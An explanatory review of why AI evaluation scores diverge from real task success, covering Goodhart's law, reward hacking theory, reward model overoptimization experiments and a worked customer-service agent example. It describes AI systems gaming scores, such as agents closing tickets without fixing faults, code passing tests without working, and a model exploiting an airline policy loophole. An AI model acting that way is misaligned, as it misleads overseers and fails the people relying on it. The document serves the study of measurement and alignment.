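# When AI evaluation scores and real task success diverge

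## What a score measures and what it stands for

Developers, buyers and regulators judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely by numbers, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, the share of programming tasks on which its code passes the tests, or the average rating users give its replies. A *score* is the number an evaluation produces, whatever its designers meant it to measure. The *intended outcome* is the real-world result people use the system to bring about, and hardly anyone wants the score for its own sake. A hospital wants patients to get the right care, software maintainers want a repair they can accept, and a client wants work worth paying for. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome.

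A useful proxy rises and falls with the intended outcome. When the proxy stops tracking that outcome, a system's score can keep rising while the people who rely on the system get no more of what they wanted, or get less. A system can also do good work and still score low.

Suppose a broadband company uses an AI agent for customer service. An *agent* is an AI model that acts in several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. This one can read customers' accounts, issue refunds, reset equipment and answer messages. The company wants customers' problems solved, but it scores the agent on the share of tickets closed, where a ticket is the file the company opens for each complaint.

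### How an evaluation produces a score

An evaluation gives a system a task, records what it does and applies a grading rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the agent's surroundings when the attempt ends. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

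Checking the database is better than taking the agent's word, but it may still not show whether the intended outcome was achieved. In the same guide, Anthropic sketches an evaluation for a support agent handling a refund. To pass, the agent must, among other things, verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less and finish within ten turns. The ticket must also end with the status "resolved" and the refund with the status "processed". A processed refund is close to what an overcharged customer wanted, but a resolved ticket is a database entry that the agent can make itself on many support desks.

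Evaluators can apply a grading rule in three ways. An *automated grader* is a program, such as a set of software tests, that marks an answer right or wrong. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it tends to reject valid answers that its author did not foresee. An *AI judge* is an AI model that grades the work of AI systems. It can grade free text and tone, but it may grade the same answer differently a second time. Anthropic advises checking it against human graders. Human experts are the standard for the other two methods, but they are slow and expensive.

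A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of problems that users reported in popular Python software. A repair succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before.

A score also depends on how it combines repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task and tries three times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. The higher figure suits a programmer who can try several repairs and keep whichever works. A help desk should use the lower one, because every customer expects the agent to get it right.

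### Reporting, choosing and training

The simplest use of a score is to report how good a system is. The broadband company's managers learn that the agent closes 60% of tickets. If they do nothing further with the figure, their use of it doesn't push it up or down.

People also use scores to choose. A buyer compares suppliers and picks the one with the highest score. A developer compares fifty versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the best, or has a model write several answers and keeps the top-scoring one (best-of-n selection). *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical organisation deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports an 89% pass rate on programming tests and 32% faster completion of tickets. Those figures favour deploying the assistant, but neither covers the needs of the security engineers or of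 the people who will use the finished software.

The third use is training. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings over many rounds so that its outputs score higher. Human ratings are too slow to collect for every round, so developers often train a *reward model* to predict them and use its predictions as the score. If the broadband company did this, its score would be two steps removed from its goal, because it would be a prediction of customers' star ratings, which are themselves a stand-in for working broadband.

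*Optimisation pressure* is how hard training, selection or tuning pushes a score upwards. Comparing two suppliers once applies a little, and thousands of rounds of training apply a lot. The pressure on a score can grow without anyone deciding that it should. For example, Anthropic recommends evaluations partly because they give a team "a hill to climb", and a team that uses them this way is now targeting a score it first used only to report performance.

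Researchers have mostly studied benchmarks and training rewards separately. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat both as one kind of measurement problem, in which selection or optimisation can expose a mismatch between a proxy and its target. They do not claim that every such failure has the same cause. At least three causes need to be distinguished, because the remedy for one may not help with another.

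### One hundred tickets

The company's ticketing software closes a ticket when three days pass without a message from the customer. The company tests the agent on 100 practice tickets, with another AI model playing the customer. It then tunes the agent to close a larger share of tickets, reruns the same 100 practice tickets, and uses the tuned agent on real complaints. After each practice or real ticket, a staff member checks the account to see whether the fault is gone. The numbers are invented.

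| Out of 100 tickets | Practice, before tuning | Practice, after tuning | Real use, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and solved | 50 | 52 | 38 |
| Closed, not solved | 10 | 33 | 40 |
| Solved, not closed | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 32 | 12 | 19 |
| **Score: all closed** | **60** | **85** | **78** |
| **Intended outcome: all solved** | **58** | **55** | **41** |

A *false pass* is work that the grader accepts even though it does not achieve the intended outcome. In the company's case, this is a ticket that closes with the fault still there. A *false fail* is work that the grader rejects even though it achieves the intended outcome, as happens whenever a satisfied customer's thank-you reply keeps the ticket open.

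A manager who saw the practice score of 85 and expected the agent to solve 85 of every hundred customer problems would find that it solved 41. The shortfall of 44 has three parts. Before tuning, the agent closed 60 of every hundred practice tickets but solved 58, a gap of 2. Tuning widened that gap to 30, which added 28. The remaining 14 come from the move to real customers, where the tuned agent solved 41 problems per hundred instead of 55.

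### A measure that never fitted

The two-point gap in the first column makes the original score look more accurate than it was. The score was wrong on 18 of every 100 tickets, but ten of those were false passes and eight were false fails, so total closures and solutions nearly matched. These errors occurred before anyone had tried to raise the score. The software records when customers stop replying, which they do both when the fault is fixed and when they give up.

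*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term "proxy displacement" for the habit of treating a convenient measure as valid without evidence that it is. In one of their examples, a health-care system targeted insurers' costs instead of patients' needs and enrolled too few Black patients. They collected 28 documented cases of several kinds of failure from education, medicine, software and law. These cases show that scores and usefulness diverge in many fields, but not how often.

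Timing and averaging can also make a score differ from real success. A line that works on the day of the check may fail again within a month. An average of 58 solved problems could include a group of customers for whom the agent solves almost none, such as those on an old type of contract.

### A measure that pressure spoils

Tuning raised closures from 60 to 85 but slightly reduced the number of tickets solved. This can happen without any cunning by the agent. Some replies fix the fault, and the customer stops writing. Others send the customer a long help article or a form to fill in, and the customer often stops writing then too. Tuning favours whatever precedes a closure, and forms are easier to produce than repairs. Before tuning, a closure was decent evidence of a solution because 50 of every 60 closed tickets were solved, but afterwards only 52 of every 85 were.

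*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry by the economist Charles Goodhart, traces the idea to monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation set targets for the quantity of money, and each country tended to pick the monetary measure that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the chosen measures had generally fared worst. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", meaning once someone tries to use it for control. He intended this as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation. The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view of social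 indicators in the same period, and added that heavy use of an indicator corrupts the activity it measures as well as the indicator itself. In one of his cases, a schools programme in Texarkana paid contractors by pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers. The wording most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Theorists have since divided the law into four variants.

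Goodhart later helped to put the remark into mathematics. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, imagine a statistician who fits a formula to unmanipulated historical data and then publishes it, as a lender might with a credit score. The people it assesses can now inflate their inputs. If an input has weight β and inflating it by an amount *a* costs (*c*/2)*a*², a person gains β for each unit of inflation and stops when the next unit would cost as much as it gains, at *a* = β/*c*. The prediction then rises by β × β/*c* = β²/*c*, but the true result does not change. The inputs with the most weight therefore attract the most manipulation, and a formula that was accurate on the old data now predicts too high.

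Hennessy and Goodhart show that, in this model, a statistician who knows what manipulation costs can restore the predictions by subtracting the expected overshoot. That knowledge is hard to get, and the broadband company lacks it, since it cannot tell in advance which replies will leave customers silent but their problem unfixed.

### A test unlike the work

The second and third columns of the table show the same tuned agent, graded by the same rule, with different customers. The AI model that plays the customer describes one fault clearly and gives up politely, while real people report two faults at once, leave out the detail that matters and write again when the line is still dead. Their persistence accounts for the fall in closures from 85 to 78, and their messier problems account for the fall in solutions from 55 to 41. Even a perfect count of solved practice tickets would therefore have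 overestimated real solutions by 14.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, current automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful a system will be in real, changing settings.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If the company had built its practice set from old tickets, and the agent's training data had included those tickets with the staff's replies, the agent could have repeated remembered answers on the test, which it could not do with new complaints.

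### Scores that are too low

False fails get less attention than false passes. Anthropic describes one in its guide, from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. A task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location, so an agent could do the task correctly and still fail. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

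A second case is harder to judge. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in an airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the expected answer allowed, and the grader marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic rightly counts this as a better solution for the user, but an airline that wrote the policy to prevent such bookings could reasonably consider it a failure. Whether a failing score is wrong depends on whose intended outcome the evaluation is supposed to measure, and many evaluations don't specify that.

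### A measurement kept in reserve

The broadband company can see all these errors only because staff inspect the accounts. Their inspection is a *held-out outcome measure*, meaning a measurement of the intended outcome that nobody uses to train, tune or select the system. Inspection costs far more than counting closures, so a real company would probably inspect a sample of tickets and accept some uncertainty in the result. Its managers would also have to resist tuning the agent on the inspectors' verdicts. The agent might well solve more problems at first, but the verdicts would then be under optimisation pressure too, and the company would need another way to find out whether the faults were gone.

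## Theory: why choosing by a score can miss the goal

When the broadband company tuned its agent, the score rose but the agent solved slightly fewer problems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional and extremal failures can occur when someone only picks the highest scorers from a pool. A causal failure requires an action that changes how the score and the goal are related, and an adversarial failure requires another party with its own goals.

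### Luck among the winners

A score usually equals the true value plus some error. Anyone who picks the highest score therefore picks partly for quality and partly for error that raised the score. This is the *regressional* variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

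Suppose a developer compares 100 versions of an agent. Let V be a version's true value, E the error in its test, and S = V + E its score. Assume that V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.414. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The best of the 100 scores therefore averages 2.51 × 1.414, or about 3.55. Since V and E have the same distribution and add up to S, each has an expected value of S/2 once the developer has seen S. The winner's expected true value is about 1.77, and the other half of its score is luck. In general:

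expected V given S = S × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

The selection still helped, because a version picked at random has an expected true value of 0. A developer who could see V directly would have got 2.51 on average. With 10,000 versions instead of 100, the best score averages 5.45, and the version with that score has an expected true value of 2.72. Under these assumptions, choosing from more versions always raises the expected true value, but it also widens the expected gap between the score and the true value.

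*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the example, the developer halves each score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the choice unchanged because the versions stay in the same order. The correction can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, as when one version has attempted 20 test tasks and another 2,000. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect itself unavoidable for any inexact measure.

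The normal model suits many real comparisons, because an average over hundreds of tasks has roughly normal error. The assumption that true values and errors have equal variance is less realistic. Fifty wordings of the same instructions may produce agents of nearly equal quality, and then most of the spread in scores is noise. If the true values have variance 0.1 and the errors have variance 1, only an eleventh of the winner's lead is real.

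### When errors have heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely far from zero. Some graders make much larger errors, for instance when a bug gives an enormous score to a rare kind of answer. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed error can cancel the benefit of selection, because as the developer raises the score a candidate must reach, the expected true value of the candidates that reach it returns to the average of the whole pool.

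The proof assumes that the true value V and the error E are independent, and that very large true values are much rarer than very large errors. It also needs the errors to have a property slightly stronger than a heavy tail. When two errors add up to a huge total, one of them must almost always be responsible. Under these assumptions, an extreme score is far more likely to come from a very large error than from very high quality. Because errors are independent of quality, ordinary candidates are as likely to have very large ones as good candidates are.

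A rough calculation shows how fast the benefit disappears. Suppose V is distributed as before, but the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x³. A candidate clears a high bar t if its error exceeds t − V, which has a probability proportional to 1/(t − V)³, or roughly (1 + 3V/t)/t³. Good candidates therefore have only a small advantage, and the average true value of those that clear the bar is about 3/t. That is 0.3 when the bar is 10 and 0.03 when it is 100. The average is 0 with no bar, so moderate selection raises it, but extreme selection removes most of that gain.

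Kwa and colleagues proved that the expected true value instead rises without limit if the error is independent of the true value and has tails thinner than any exponential, as normal error does, provided true value itself has no ceiling. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also trace the difference to the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, in which it harms the goal.

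Developers who train on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each output. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. A tuned model could behave exactly as before except in one reply out of 100,000, where it produces text that the reward model rates at a million. Its average score would rise by 10 with only a tiny KL penalty, but its users would gain nothing. This result does not require independent errors, but it shows only that such models exist. Whether training would find one depends on how the training is done.

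Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random text looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for a chatbot's text. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A deliberate search for strings with extreme scores found only small gains. This is evidence against heavy tails in these two models, both of which are small by today's standards.

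Light-tailed errors are less reassuring when they depend on quality, as Kwa and colleagues think they usually do. In one of their examples, the true value V is normally distributed. The grader scores candidates exactly right when V is outside the range −1 to 1, and otherwise makes normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. These errors have light tails, but nearly all the very highest scorers are middling candidates with large positive errors, and strong selection never raises the expected true value past about 1. This kind of dependence may explain why true quality still falls under heavy optimisation in experiments with light-tailed reward models.

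Most benchmark scores have a ceiling, so the heavy-tail theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Their problem is that wrong answers can pass. Suppose an agent solves a hard programming task on 1% of attempts and gets a wrong program past the tests on another 2%. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Only a third of passing programs work, so a developer who keeps one that passes ends up with a working program about 32% of the time. With more attempts, the chance of getting a pass approaches 100%, but the chance that the developer keeps a working program never exceeds a third.

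### Outside the familiar range

In the *extremal* variant, optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which people observed the link between score and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings predict storm damage well only below that limit. The same failure can occur without such a threshold if the rule relating score to goal was always a simplification. For example, a straight line may fit a curve closely over the range of the data and miss badly beyond it.

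A reward model could fail in this way with answer length. If all its training examples were 300 words or shorter, and the longer ones were more complete, it might give higher scores to longer answers in general. Training a model against it could then produce 3,000-word answers, even though people had never rated answers that long.

Regressional error grows steadily, and a developer can estimate it from ordinary data. Extremal failure is harder to foresee, as *Embedded Agency* points out, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning, and ordinary data don't include cases beyond the point where it changes.

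### Changing the thing measured

A *causal* failure happens when someone using the measure acts in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the planner understood the original relationship perfectly. A milder case is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests were correlated partly because some pupils were better at taking tests, so after the training each score predicts the other less well. The crudest case is a teacher who alters the grades.

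In the *adversarial* variant, someone else exploits the measure. The contractors in Texarkana who taught pupils the test answers are one example. Another is the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras to kill. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account of the cobra case, the authority creates the adversary by attaching a reward to the measure, which fits AI training rather well. A model can learn to pass tests without fixing the software even if it started with no aim opposed to its developer's.

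The four variants often occur together, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn against diagnosing one from its symptoms. Suppose a coding agent's pass rate climbs, but maintainers accept no more of its repairs than before. If luck explains the climb, the chosen version should score lower on new tasks. In an extremal failure, higher scores would still go with higher acceptance among ordinary repairs, but not among the top scorers. An investigator would have to find out what changed the tests or the agent's approach to them, and who benefited, to establish a causal or adversarial failure.

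### Effort moves to the measured task

Economists studied a version of this problem in employment long before reward models existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer measures only some of them and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to those measurements. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

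Whether a bonus does this damage depends on how the tasks interact. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, a bonus for test results can benefit both. If each hour spent teaching basic skills makes an hour of teaching thinking harder for the teacher, the best bonus is smaller and can be zero or even negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, under certain assumptions, the best contract between a homeowner and a builder has no bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not care. They assume that the job is worthless without some care, that the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and that an hour takes the same effort whichever task it goes to. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, only time spent on punctuality earns extra pay, so the builder spends none on care and the job is worthless.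 With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and will follow the homeowner's wishes.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. An output has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the AI system has limited computation to divide among them. A number λ between 0 and 1 is the extent to which the score, rather than what the developer wants, drives the system's behaviour. A scored quality with true weight w and weight r in the score has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w. An unscored quality has an effective weight of only (1 − λ)w. The system therefore never puts more effort into unscored qualities than the developer would want, and normally puts in less.

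The size of the loss depends on λ. In a simple example, two qualities are equally valuable but only one is scored (r = w = 1), and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Splitting effort equally gives the most total value. With λ at 0.5, the system spends 80% of its effort on the scored quality and loses about 5% of that maximum value. With λ at 0.9, it spends 99% of its effort on the scored quality and loses about 23%.

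The assumption of limited effort fits AI systems reasonably well, since every answer uses finite computation. The assumption that tasks compete fits less well, because careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so an unscored quality can improve along with a scored one. Wang and Huang accept that this weakens their effect, though the effect disappears only if every unscored quality moves perfectly with the scored ones. The homeowner's total loss occurs only under the strictest form of competition between tasks, which few evaluations come close to.

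Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair can go wrong in its own way, so the cost of testing every combination outgrows most budgets. Their argument against grading the final result as a whole is weaker. They count such a grade as covering one quality because it is one number, but one number can reflect many qualities. For example, a check on whether a customer's broadband works reflects every tool the agent used to fix it.

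In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the measured work has some value. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) drops that assumption for machine-learning contests. Contestants divide their effort between creative work, which the organiser wants, and mechanical work, which only inflates the measured result. AI has made the mechanical work easy, and in the model contestants do too much of it.

### Features left out of the score

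*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how bad the outcome can get when a score leaves something out. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on a shared resource, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. One example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The objective includes only revenue and the quality of engagement.

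Suppose the service starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being. These values are invented, but together they use up exactly the resource available.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Score at maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

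At first the designers benefit, because the service had too little revenue and engagement. Past the midpoint, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in the score, and the service ends up worse than it began.

Here the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It assumes that pushing any attribute far enough makes the result either impossible or undesirable, and that the system optimises a fixed, incomplete objective to its limit. True value then eventually falls below any chosen level, provided the omitted attributes can fall low enough. This typically happens because each further gain in the measured attributes adds less value and takes more away from the omitted ones.

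Real systems meet these conditions only in part. Training stops after a finite number of rounds and companies revise their objectives, both of which help in the model. The recommendation service reaches its highest possible true value at the midpoint and should have stopped there. A developer can also keep true value rising by revising the objective often enough to cover whichever attributes currently matter most relative to the resources they use, until the leading attributes matter equally. This works if the system changes the world slowly between revisions and doesn't waste resources. A system that could hold every omitted attribute constant would also be safe, because each gain in its score would be a real gain, but the developer may not know what the omitted attributes are. The theorem's worst case best describes situations where an old score stays in use for years while harms it doesn't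 measure build up.

### Proxies that nobody can game

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows when an incomplete score is harmless. A *policy* is a complete rule for what a system does in each situation. A proxy is *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true goal ranks the other higher. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never reduce true value.

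Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no plan with a higher proxy score has a lower true value.

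That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true goal. One that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true goal. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although the second is better. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a system can choose among all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does or gives every policy the same score. This is because long-run reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If the proxy's weights are in different proportions from the goal's, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that already score nearly as well as possible.

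A useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently. A buyer choosing among five finished systems is choosing from a finite list, but the buyer's test may not be such a proxy. Training a language model is closer to the randomised case, because the model's outputs are random and training can shift their probabilities by tiny amounts.

The definition is strict because any reversal counts, no matter how small it is or how unlikely it is to come up in training. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their theorem shows that almost no simplified reward can be guaranteed safe from hacking, but it is little help in predicting how a particular training run will go.

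### When the score is the goal

None of these mechanisms applies in one case from mathematics. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) considers a system that must prove a precisely stated theorem, with a sound proof checker as the judge. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs. The user wants a valid proof and the score records whether there is one, so the score and the intended outcome coincide.

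In the earlier programming example, 100 attempts produced a pass 95% of the time but a working program only 32% of the time. A theorem-proving system with the same 1% rate of genuine success and a sound checker would produce an accepted proof within 100 attempts about 63% of the time, and every accepted proof would be valid. Extra attempts would then increase only real success, so strong optimisation pressure would be desirable.

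Whether the score matches the goal depends on the statement being proved as well as the checker. If someone translates a conjecture into the checker's language and accidentally adds a condition that makes it easy, the system can prove the easy version and the checker will correctly accept it. A mathematician may also want a proof that explains why the theorem is true, but the checker doesn't measure how well a proof explains. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also note that not every reward used in mathematical training is perfectly aligned.

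Most tasks have no such judge. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention code that passes every supplied test but fails on an untested input. In driving, developers often train a system to imitate people, but people roll through stop signs. Imitation also gives little weight to rare events, so a system can improve its average score by matching human drivers more closely on wide, empty roads while getting worse at avoiding hazards.

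### How large is the gap?

The size of an error in a score is a poor guide to the harm it causes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which an agent can reach a valuable final goal through a stepping stone. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives a twentieth of the final reward for being on the stepping stone. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can get more reward, so it does best under the proxy by staying on the stepping stone forever and never reaching the goal.

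Even in the simplest model, a developer cannot determine the gap between the winner's score and its true quality from scores alone. In the earlier example, the developer has 100 versions of an agent, with a top score of 3.55 and a score variance of 2. If true quality accounts for 1.6 of that variance, the winner's expected true value is 2.84. If it accounts for only 0.4, the expected true value is 0.71. The developer would see the same kind of score list in both cases.

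Testing every version again would help a little, because large changes in the scores between runs would reveal a lot of random error. However, a grader that gives long answers higher scores will do so both times, so retesting can't separate that preference from quality. The other theories have similar unknowns, such as Wang and Huang's λ, or how far an omitted attribute can fall. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation, which also requires new measurements.

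Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the single score with a large family of specific requirements, each with its own test cases and threshold for acceptable performance. They train the system on some requirements and check it on new ones from the same family. The *mis-alignment gap* is the difference in average squared shortfall between the two groups, with all losses and thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their assumptions, estimating that gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 test cases by the simpler of their two methods. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of test cases by about eight under this method and by about four under the more elaborate one. Both methods measure the gap only for the chosen family of requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a family that captures what people want.

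## Controlled experiments that keep a second measure in reserve

Theory explains how a score can diverge from its goal, but not by how much. Experimenters can measure the gap by training or selecting a system on one score while recording a better measure that isn't used in training or selection. They then increase the optimisation pressure in steps and see where the two measures diverge. The broadband company did something similar when it inspected accounts, but only before and after tuning.

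### A large model in place of people

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Fitting a curve takes many ratings, and human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

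They applied pressure in two ways, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the proxy's scores.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten replies to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for a single question are noisy, but averaged over many questions, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

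### The two curves

To compare amounts of pressure, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point. They used the KL divergence. If the optimised model gives reply y the probability p(y) and the original model gives it q(y), then

KL = sum over all replies of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y))

The KL divergence is the average, over replies the optimised model writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each reply is than under the original model. It is zero if the two models behave identically. If the optimised model writes only replies that have become ten times as likely, it is log 10, about 2.3. For best-of-n selection, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of replies from which the best is chosen.

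The curves use the square root of the KL divergence, written d, because for small changes in behaviour the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. With the original model's average gold score set to zero, the fitted curves are:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Broadly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it.

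Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of β times that distance.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. These values are invented, and the gold score is in standard deviations.

| Replies to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
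|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

In this example, a developer who stops at 100 replies gets 94% of the best possible gain. Going far past the peak does little harm because d grows very slowly with n. Reinforcement learning does not limit d in this way, since each round starts from where the last one finished. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.2, its gold score would peak at 1.48 when d is about 7.4 and return to zero when d is about 20. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also moved much further from the original model and reached a somewhat higher peak.

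Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised harder before the gold score fell. Extra preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it performed better at the start, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Only two sizes of language model were tested.

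Independent, normally distributed error would only have slowed the rise, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline past the peak to extremal failure. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also expected no adversarial failures from models as weak as theirs, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of such failures.

They also tried the usual precaution, a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning. The penalty had an effect like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they cautioned that this could depend on the training settings.

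Collecting new preference data partway through should help more. If a developer divides the same total distance into k equal stages and trains a new proxy before each, the formula predicts a gain in gold score of βd log k. In the reinforcement learning example, two stages would raise the score at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to about 2.5. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which the researchers did not test.

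### What later experiments added

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's choices between replies. These methods can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits results from these methods, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve. Its reserved measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to one written by a person.

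The 2022 experiments did not yield a simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached.

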